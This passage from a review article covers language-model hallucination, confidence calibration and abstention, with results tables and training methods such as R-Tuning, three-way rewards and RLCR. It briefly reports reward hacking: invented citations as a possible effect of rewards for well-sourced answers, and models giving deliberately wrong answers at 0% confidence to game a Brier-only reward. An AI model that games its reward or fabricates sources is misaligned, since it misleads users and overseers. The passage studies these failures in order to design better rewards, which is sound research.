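*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive explanation on invented references, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine and 12 versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the pretrained ones, which would be consistent with training that rewarded answers that look well sourced. But the increase was not largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted before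 running the models. Post-trained models may simply be better at following an instruction to provide references. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could settle the question.

### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce more text and has no mechanism for withholding it. In their view, its probabilities reflect patterns in language rather than knowledge, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. They propose an external system that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the check fails.

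The objection is somewhat convincing about pretrained models, which Kalai and colleagues agree will make errors, but much less so about abstention. "I don't know" is also text, so a model can produce it without any special mechanism. The model still has to abstain on the right questions, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were far from random. GPT-4o's internal probabilities also separated its right answers from its wrong ones well. An external checker can be very reliable, but only for facts that its database covers.

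*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) makes a more modest criticism. It accepts that abstention and better calibration help, but points out that the model still fails at the task because its picture of the world is incomplete. Better incentives would lead the model to abstain on some questions it now gets wrong, but they wouldn't supply the right answers.

Users might not want a model to abstain so often. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's abstentions lost it about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 56 wrong ones. Users should prefer the abstentions if they think a wrong answer does more than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. But they can only weigh the two if they notice the errors, and the participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment often didn't. A company that chose models by user ratings could then favour guessing as much as one that chose them by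 accuracy. Neither version of Kalai and colleagues' paper measures how users react to a model that abstains more.

Current models guess too often even when the prompt states a penalty for wrong answers. The four models in the *Nature* experiment generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that smaller open models abstained much more when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, but hardly responded to the threshold.

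A model that followed every stated rule might still guess when the prompt had no rule. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Their proposal would remove the penalty for abstaining on the main benchmarks, but developers would still have to decide how cautious a model should be by default.

### What the explanation leaves open

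Invented references are a problem for the argument about one-off facts. Publications usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so few should be one-offs, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may just be a poor way to store titles. That would be consistent with their general bound, but counting one-off facts couldn't then predict this kind of error.

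The grading argument also doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions. OpenAI faced the same leaderboards when it developed o4-mini, which abstained on 3%. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom over how often their models abstain, even when leaderboards score only accuracy, and the theory doesn't predict how they will use it.

Incentives alone also don't explain how well a model ranks its answers by how likely they are to be correct. A penalty for wrong answers encourages abstaining when confidence is low, whether or not confidence reliably indicates which answers are correct.

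## Confidence scores and whether models act on them, 2025 to 2026

Better incentives help only if a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones and acts on that confidence. Recent studies have tested both conditions. Larger models usually have better-calibrated confidence, but much of the improvement comes from their higher accuracy, and the evidence is mixed on whether they are better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

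### Stated confidence in twelve models

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models to answer questions from SimpleQA, medical exams and competition maths, and to state their confidence. Larger models tended to be more accurate, with lower calibration error and a better area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC).

The study is named after its metric, the Behavioral Alignment Score, which uses the penalty of $t/(1-t)$ that Kalai and colleagues proposed for wrong answers. A user with threshold $t$ accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence $s$ is at least $t$, and the metric averages the user's score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer earns $s$. A wrong one earns

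$$\int_0^s -\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = s + \ln(1-s),$$

which is −0.19 at 50% confidence but −3.6 at 99%. Never answering earns 0.

All twelve models scored below 0 on SimpleQA, so a user who picked a threshold at random would have done better on average by ignoring the models. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 49% to 84%. The table shows seven of the models. ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. Average confidence is therefore at most accuracy plus ECE, and should be close to that limit for models this overconfident. The last column gives AURC converted to the relative version, where 0 is perfect ranking and 1 is random.

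| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, at most | BAS | Relative AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 84.2% | 93% | −3.86 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 70.5% | 92% | −1.30 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | 82.6% | 94% | −1.63 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 68.8% | 89% | −1.26 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | 64.2% | 93% | −1.09 | 0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% | 58.5% | 71% | −0.66 | 0.57 |
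| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | 52.7% | 83% | −0.48 | 0.72 |

GPT-4o was 12.5 points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini and its ECE was 13.7 points lower, but its average confidence was about the same and it ranked its answers no better. The three Mistral models showed a similar pattern, except that the smallest ranked its answers no better than chance. The relative figures are uncertain by about 0.1, so small differences mean little. The two reasoning models, GPT-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, ranked their answers better than the other five, even though GPT-oss-120b was only 12% accurate.

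Wu and colleagues also recalibrated five models using held-out questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, this cut ECE from 68.1% to 1.5% and raised the BAS from −2.97 to 0.024. But a model with accuracy $a$ that always stated $a$ as its confidence would score $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$, which is 0.020 at Llama's accuracy of 19.4%. Stating 100% confidence in every right answer and 0% in every wrong one would have scored 0.194. Recalibration therefore stopped the stated confidence from doing harm, but left it almost useless for choosing which questions to answer.

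The prompt used to elicit confidence also affects BAS. When Llama was prompted for three candidate answers with a probability for each, its BAS rose to −0.25 without any recalibration. Accuracy and AURC stayed about the same in the five models tested this way.

### Calibration that comes from accuracy

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) found the same pattern in eleven smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions from ARC-Challenge and questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both tests. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards this nearly fixed level, not because they became more cautious.

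The table shows the Qwen2.5 models on the science questions. Platt scaling recalibrates the scores by fitting a slope and an intercept on held-out questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
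| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

The smallest model became very well calibrated after Platt scaling, although its confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Temperature scaling often failed even to fix calibration, because it can lower a stated 90% towards 50% but never below it. If a model's stated confidence is always above 50% but it is right only 25% of the time, temperature scaling cannot bring its ECE below 0.25. Gemma 3 1B's ECE on the science questions fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling and to 0.030 with Platt scaling, whose intercept can move confidence below 50%.

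AUROC rose with size in the Qwen family, including on TruthfulQA, where it went from 0.48 to 0.63. It hardly changed across the Llama models. Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was 0.51.

Shen then looked for thresholds that guaranteed an error rate of at most 20%, using 200 labelled questions and a method much like Geifman and El-Yaniv's. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had one. In two of these, the model answered at least 93% of the science questions, and its overall error rate was already well below 20%, so it met the limit almost entirely because of its accuracy. In the third, Qwen2.5 14B answered 44% of the TruthfulQA questions with an error rate of 14%, compared with 21.5% on the whole test, so the confidence score did help. No combination passed at a 10% limit, partly because 200 questions are too few for strict guarantees.

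### Evidence of better ranking

Reasoning models give better evidence that ranking improves with size. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested seven of them on three difficult multiple-choice tests. Besides stated confidence, they used the words in each chain of thought. They counted hedges such as "maybe" and checks such as "let me check", and computed

$$\frac{\text{hedges}}{\text{checks}+1}.$$

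A high ratio suggests that the model raised doubts without resolving them. The combined score is the standardised stated confidence minus the standardised ratio. The table gives the average AUROC over the three tests for the four models with full reasoning text and known sizes.

| Model | Combined score | Stated confidence | Hedge ratio | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
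| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| GPT-oss, 20 billion | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-oss, 120 billion | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Stated confidence improved with size in both families, while the hedge ratio showed no clear trend. The smallest model's reasoning already contained useful signs of error, but its stated percentage reflected them poorly. The larger models may therefore have improved more at reporting uncertainty than at detecting errors. Four models from two families are too few to settle this, and the rise in the combined score from 0.77 to 0.84 does not separate the effect of size from that of differences in training.

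These AUROCs are much higher than Shen's, possibly because Pandey and colleagues let the models reason before stating their confidence. Shen prompted models for a letter and a number straight away. The models and questions also differed.

Chains of thought with no hedges led to a right answer 96% of the time. They made up a quarter of the responses, but the share ranged from 1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it depends heavily on how a model writes or how its developer summarises the reasoning. Pandey and colleagues checked the 54 apparent errors and judged eight to be real, which would raise the accuracy to 99.4%. That is probably too high, because they did not check the answers marked right for grading errors.

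The pooled results for Yan and Guo's decision-only models were mixed, but the results by subject favour larger models more. ECE was lower for the 4-billion-parameter model than for the 0.8-billion one in medicine, law and finance, and higher only on general questions. Converting the published AURCs to the relative version also shows where ranking improved between the 2-billion and 4-billion models, which were trained in the same way.

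| Subject | Accuracy, 2 billion | Accuracy, 4 billion | Relative AURC, 2 billion | Relative AURC, 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 74.0% | 75.7% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Medicine | 89.5% | 91.2% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Law | 68.7% | 77.2% | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Finance | 76.5% | 83.6% | 0.27 | 0.19 |

In law and finance, ranking improved more than the rise in accuracy alone would explain. The improvement was barely visible in the pooled figures because medical questions make up about two thirds of the benchmark. Each model size had only one training run, so the gains could be partly luck.

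### Reading truth from internal activations

The clearest scaling trend comes from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained them to judge short factual statements. One pair says that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army, which is true, or in the Marine Corps, which is false. With a million labelled examples, the probe's error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, fell from 0.18 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Across seven sizes the error was close to

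$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%, so halving it takes a model about 23 times as large. The same kind of law held in four other families, but the reduction per doubling varied from 7% in Ministral-3 to 24% in Qwen3.5.

Probes on larger models also needed fewer labels. The probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, compared with 240 for the largest.

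This is strong evidence that larger models contain more information that probes can read about whether a statement is true, which agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' finding that larger models were better at evaluating proposed answers. But these probes were tested on statements from a database instead of the models' own answers. Larger models store more facts, so they should do better on this test even if they are no better at detecting their own mistakes. A model often answers a question wrongly because it lacks the fact that a probe would need to detect the error.

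### Confidence in models of similar accuracy

Even models of about the same size can differ a lot in how informative their confidence is. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 8,000 factual questions at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. The confidence score was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Cacioli measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness this score removes:

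$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}.$$

$H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is right, and $I$ is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces it. Suppose a model is right half the time, so $H$ is 1 bit. If half its answers have high confidence and 80% of those are right, while the other half have low confidence and 20% of those are right, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. $I$ is then 0.28 bits, and the measure is 0.28. A model that gives every answer the same confidence gets 0, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

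On trivia questions, the measure ranged from 0.15 for Gemma 2 to 0.30 for the pretrained Llama 3. Accuracy did not predict the measure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.80 on trivia and 0.00 on a second set of questions. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction would occur by chance a third of the time.

An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse relationship between accuracy and this measure. Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that the automatic grader often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Fixing this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 13 points and moved the model from first to third on the measure. Some grading errors remain, so the exact order of the models is uncertain.

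The differences affect selective prediction. Llama 3 Instruct was less accurate than Gemma 2 across all the questions (58.4% against 62.7%), but more accurate on the half that each model was most confident about (82.8% against 80.1%).

Cacioli also used signal detection theory, which treats the scores of right and wrong answers as two overlapping bell-shaped distributions that can differ in width. In Mistral 7B, the scores of right answers varied more than those of wrong answers, while in the pretrained Llama 3 they varied less. These widths affect how many right answers a strict threshold keeps. On the fitted curves, a threshold that accepts 5% of wrong answers keeps 39% of right answers for Mistral and 37% for Llama, although Llama has the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.79).

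Since all four models are about the same size, the study cannot test whether confidence improves with scale.

### Steering confidence

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence. GPT-4o first had to answer 1,000 questions, then could abstain on the same ones. They also tested Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The models' confidence in the first phase predicted which questions they declined in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence was a much stronger predictor than the question's difficulty or wording.

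GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but the change from abstaining to answering was gradual. The fitted curve gives an abstention rate of about 79% at 50% confidence and 29% at 95% confidence. This helps explain why abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy by much less than a fixed threshold on the same confidence score would have.

Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for confidence derived from token probabilities. Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the models' decisions partly followed the less informative signal.

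In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence directly. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and found the average difference in its activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

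This shows that the activations affect abstention, but not that they represent confidence in being right. The researchers selected high-confidence and low-confidence cases by the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, so the difference in activations between the two groups would tend to change abstention even if it contained no information about correctness. They estimate that shifts in confidence explained 67% of the effect, but they measured confidence by the same subtraction. Gemma chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when this measure was negative, and the explanation is close to a restatement of the result.

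Steering also did little to make abstention more selective. Compared with the strongest push towards high confidence, the strongest push towards low confidence prevented about 29 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 30 right ones. This is partly because Gemma's confidence predicted correctness only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told GPT-4o to estimate its chance of being right without writing it down, and to ask an all-knowing model for help if that chance was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. According to the fitted model, when GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained about 30% of the time with a threshold of 20% and 75% of the time with a threshold of 80%. If it had followed the instruction exactly, it would always have answered at the 20% threshold. GPT-4o evidently used both its confidence and the threshold,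 but imprecisely.

The researchers excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. With the original threshold prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%, so they had another model write 20 rewordings of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The results therefore show how confidence affects abstention once a prompt has produced it, but are weaker evidence of how often models abstain under ordinary prompts.

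### Penalties that models ignore

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded far less when the prompt stated a penalty instead of a threshold. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and a set of school maths problems. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and an error lost between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of $\lambda$, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if confidence is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold, which the prompt did not give, is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

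The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their stated confidence also changed little with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty for a wrong answer does not affect the chance that an answer is right.

The table shows five models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by $1+\lambda$. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a simple rule had accepted its answers only when its stated confidence was above the threshold.

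| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score, model's decisions | Score, rule applied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

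GPT-5-nano lost points mainly because it didn't act on its stated confidence. That confidence averaged about 51%, which gives an expected score of −4.4 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, but the model answered anyway. Applying the expected-score rule to its stated confidence removed nearly all the loss. Qwen3-Next's bigger problem was that its stated confidence was too high. About half its decisions matched the rule, but its confidence was so inflated that following the rule still lost many points.

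The rule improved the score of all ten models, but at high penalties all ten still scored below 0 on this test, so abstaining on every question would have been better. The rule helped much less on the easier GPQA questions, where Gemini 3 Flash's score, averaged over all penalties, rose only from 0.366 to 0.386.

The prompt might have encouraged answering, since it asked each model to "provide your best answer". Wang and colleagues tried a version that also told models to abstain if they were not confident enough, which made almost no difference. But the new version kept the request for a best answer, so that request could still have encouraged models to answer.

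### Problems the models could tell were unsolvable

Maths problems with missing or contradictory information test a different kind of self-knowledge, because no model could solve them, however skilled. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had instructions to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem could not be solved. They abstained on 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. In both families tested at two sizes, the larger model abstained more often.

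The researchers then looked for signs that the models had detected the flaw. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end in most of the models. The researchers also interrupted failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In some attempts, the model had run out of its 10,000 tokens without answering, often after repeatedly returning to the missing information. More than half of these produced "I don't know" at some interruption.

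Each interruption gives a model another chance to abstain, so this probably overstates how firmly it had recognised the flaw. In another test, the researchers asked the models mid-reasoning to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and many did so correctly. That prompt revealed that the problem was unanswerable, so the test measures whether a model can find a flaw when told that one exists.

Better evidence comes from an intervention that monitored the model's activations during reasoning and steered it towards abstaining when the activations indicated that the problem was unsolvable.

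| Model | Abstained, unaided | Abstained, with monitor | Solvable problems right, unaided | Solvable problems right, with monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

Abstention rose by 24 to 53 points, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points. If the activations had not contained usable information, that much extra abstention should have lowered that accuracy far more. The probe needed thousands of labelled problems, and it may partly detect how the researchers created the unsolvable ones. But the model whose monitor helped least already abstained most often, and the models differed much less with monitors than without them. For this kind of problem,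 much of the difference between the models seems to come from their policies for when to abstain.

### Comparing the experiments

The steering and penalty studies seem to contradict each other, but they asked models to do different things.

| Study | Questions | How the prompt presented abstention | What the model had to work out | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumaran and colleagues, second phase | Multiple-choice facts | A fifth option, described as the safe choice | Whether an option was clearly right | 27% to 82% abstention in the four models kept |
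| Kumaran and colleagues, fourth phase | The same | A request for help below a stated threshold | Its confidence | More abstention at higher thresholds |
| Wang and colleagues | Exam questions and maths | A reply worth 0 points | Its confidence and the threshold implied by the penalty | Almost no abstention |
| *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* | Unsolvable maths | "I don't know" if the problem lacks information | Whether the problem was solvable | 17% to 54% abstention |

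A model can abstain based on its confidence and still set a poor confidence threshold. In the second phase, the prompt encouraged caution, and models abstained often, mostly on questions where they had low confidence. In the penalty experiment, the prompt asked for a best answer, and models hardly abstained. Both results fit a policy in which confidence affects which questions a model declines, and the prompt's wording affects how many it declines more than the penalty for an error does.

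The choice of models is probably not the only reason for the difference. Both studies tested versions of Qwen3-Next, although the versions had different post-training, which makes that comparison imperfect. GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question in the penalty experiment but had abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions when no penalty was stated. Models may have learned to decline obscure factual questions but not difficult reasoning problems.

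It is less clear whether stating the threshold would have improved the results of the penalty experiment. These models can easily convert a penalty of 10 into a threshold of 91%, and the smaller models that Moon tested hardly responded even to a stated threshold. Giving the same models the same questions, with the rule stated as a penalty in one condition and as a threshold in another, would separate a failure to work out the threshold from a failure to follow it.

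## Training models to abstain, 2023 to 2026

Training models to abstain is a direct test of whether good abstention is a separate skill. If a model abstains at the wrong times only because its policy is bad, a threshold on its existing confidence score should work as well as special training, but training should work better if the score itself is poor. From 2023, researchers tried several ways of training language models to abstain, and in October 2026 two groups compared such training with thresholds.

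### Fine-tuning on refusals

The earliest methods trained models on examples of abstaining. *R-Tuning* (2023) sorted training questions by whether the model could answer them, replaced the answers to those it couldn't with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on the result. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) also trained models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) report in *Abstain-R1* that this training raised accuracy on the questions the models answered but lowered the share of all questions they got right.

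When Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used R-Tuning as a baseline in *TruthRL*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost more than half of its right answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model declined about three times as many questions as before, but 63% of the answers it still gave were wrong, compared with 62% before training. On average, its refusals were no better than random. The same model also lost accuracy when the training data contained no refusals, so part of the problem was that fine-tuning had made its answers worse.

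The high number of refusals is surprising because Wei and colleagues labeled a training question "I don't know" only if all 256 answers they sampled from the model were wrong. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly gets at least one right answer in 256 tries 92% of the time, so nearly all such questions had an answer as their label. One plausible explanation is that "I don't know" is the only label that repeats, which makes it much easier to learn than thousands of separate facts.

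Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to give a confidence score instead of refusing to answer. They graded models' answers as right or wrong, then fine-tuned a small set of added parameters to predict the grade. About a thousand graded answers were enough to beat the usual prompting and sampling methods, and the score also worked on kinds of questions absent from the training data. On open-ended questions, a classifier that used only the unchanged model's activations did not perform well, so the fine-tuning did more than set a threshold.

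Without the training, more accurate Llama and Mistral models were only slightly better at ranking their answers by prompted confidence, and no better calibrated. Even the best of them did far worse than the worst of the trained models. The trained models could also predict other models' errors, probably because much of what they learned was which questions are hard.

### A reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning can reward abstention directly. Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average. If abstaining earns $r$ instead of 0, the model therefore scores best by answering only when $p$ is above $(1+r)/2$.

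They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group has one "I don't know" and three wrong answers. If all four earn −1, the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-way reward, "I don't know" earns 0 and the average is −0.75, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. If two of the wrong answers had been right, the average would be 0.25 and training would make "I don't know" less likely.

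The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without looking anything up.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 23% | 61% | 16% | 73% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 29% | 71% | 1% | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 10% | 11% | 79% | 54% |
| Three-way reward | 19% | 13% | 69% | 41% |
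| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 32% | 53% | 15% | 62% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% | 63% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 47% | 63% |
| Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 49% | 40% |

With the three-way reward, Llama gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and only one fewer right answer per 100 questions. The right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated abstention, as it did in Song and colleagues' maths experiment. Even with the three-way reward, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the hardest set, where abstaining on every question would have scored higher.

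Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on medical exam questions with four options.

| Reward for abstaining | Best threshold | Granite 2B declined | Granite 2B right | Qwen3 4B declined | Qwen3 4B right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 46% | 7% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 15% | 16% | 56% |
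| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 0% | 41% | 48% |

The behaviour in the first row is optimal under the reward, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Qwen then became more cautious fairly gradually, while Granite stopped answering altogether. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but a swing from 0% to 100% is too large to be noise. On maths problems without options, the reward alone did not teach Granite to abstain, because it almost never said "I don't know" before training and so there was almost nothing to reinforce.

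### A reward for accurate confidence

The three-way reward trains a model for one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model always answer and state a confidence $q$. Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score, the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome. A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, so the expected reward is

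$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq - q^2$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(p-q)$, so the best confidence to report is $p$. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, reporting 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while reporting 90% gives 0.27. Reporting $p$ gives an average reward of $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

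The point for correctness matters. With only the Brier score, an honest model with a 40% chance of being right would average −0.24, and it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and found that it does occur in practice. They also show that averaging Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule over thresholds gives rewards without this flaw. RLCR is the case where a threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$:

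$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

RLCR therefore trains for all thresholds at once, with less weight on strict ones. Equal weights would give the Behavioral Alignment Score from the previous section.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. They then tested it on six other sets, including trivia, maths and science. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

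| Confidence score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets, AUROC | Other sets, ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated, before training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after right-or-wrong reward | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Answer's token probability, same model | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier, same model | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, after RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

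RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and greatly improved calibration. But the token probability, which needed no confidence training, ranked the answers slightly better than RLCR did. Someone who set the threshold by counting errors on held-out HotpotQA questions would have gained nothing from RLCR. RLCR clearly ranked answers best on the other six datasets, which is better evidence that it taught the model something the token probability didn't capture.

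### Unanswerable questions

Abstain-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Liang and colleagues trained to decline questions with missing information or false premises and to explain what is wrong with them. They first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. For an answerable problem, the reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". For an unanswerable one, the reward is 0.3 for "I don't know", plus another 0.7 for a correct explanation.

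This reward teaches only one of the two kinds of abstention. Suppose a question is unanswerable with probability $u$, the model would get it right with probability $p$ if it is answerable, and the model's explanation would be correct. Abstaining earns $u-(1-u)$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so abstaining is better when

$$u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}.$$

That threshold is between 50% and 67%. If a question is clearly answerable but the model has no information about the answer, guessing is its best option.

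Liang and colleagues tested the model on their own benchmark, Abstain-Test, and on Abstain-QA, which they did not use in training. The table adds an estimated AUROC for telling the two kinds of question apart, calculated with the same bell-curve approximation as for the robot questions above.

| Model | Abstain-Test: unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | AUROC | Abstain-QA: unanswerable declined | Answerable declined | AUROC |
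| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% | 19% | 0.38 | 30% | 15% | 0.64 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 68% | 20% | 0.82 | 40% | 17% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 12% | 0.83 | 35% | 9% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% | 11% | 0.85 | 31% | 4% | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52% | 9% | 0.84 | 9% | 0.2% | 0.86 |

Abstain-R1 declined more unanswerable questions than models many times its size. It also declined about twice as many answerable ones, so on this estimate it was no better than the larger models at telling the two kinds apart. The larger models mostly had a higher threshold for declining. DeepSeek-R1 was the extreme case, declining almost no questions on Abstain-QA, although an estimate based on a 0.2% rate is uncertain.

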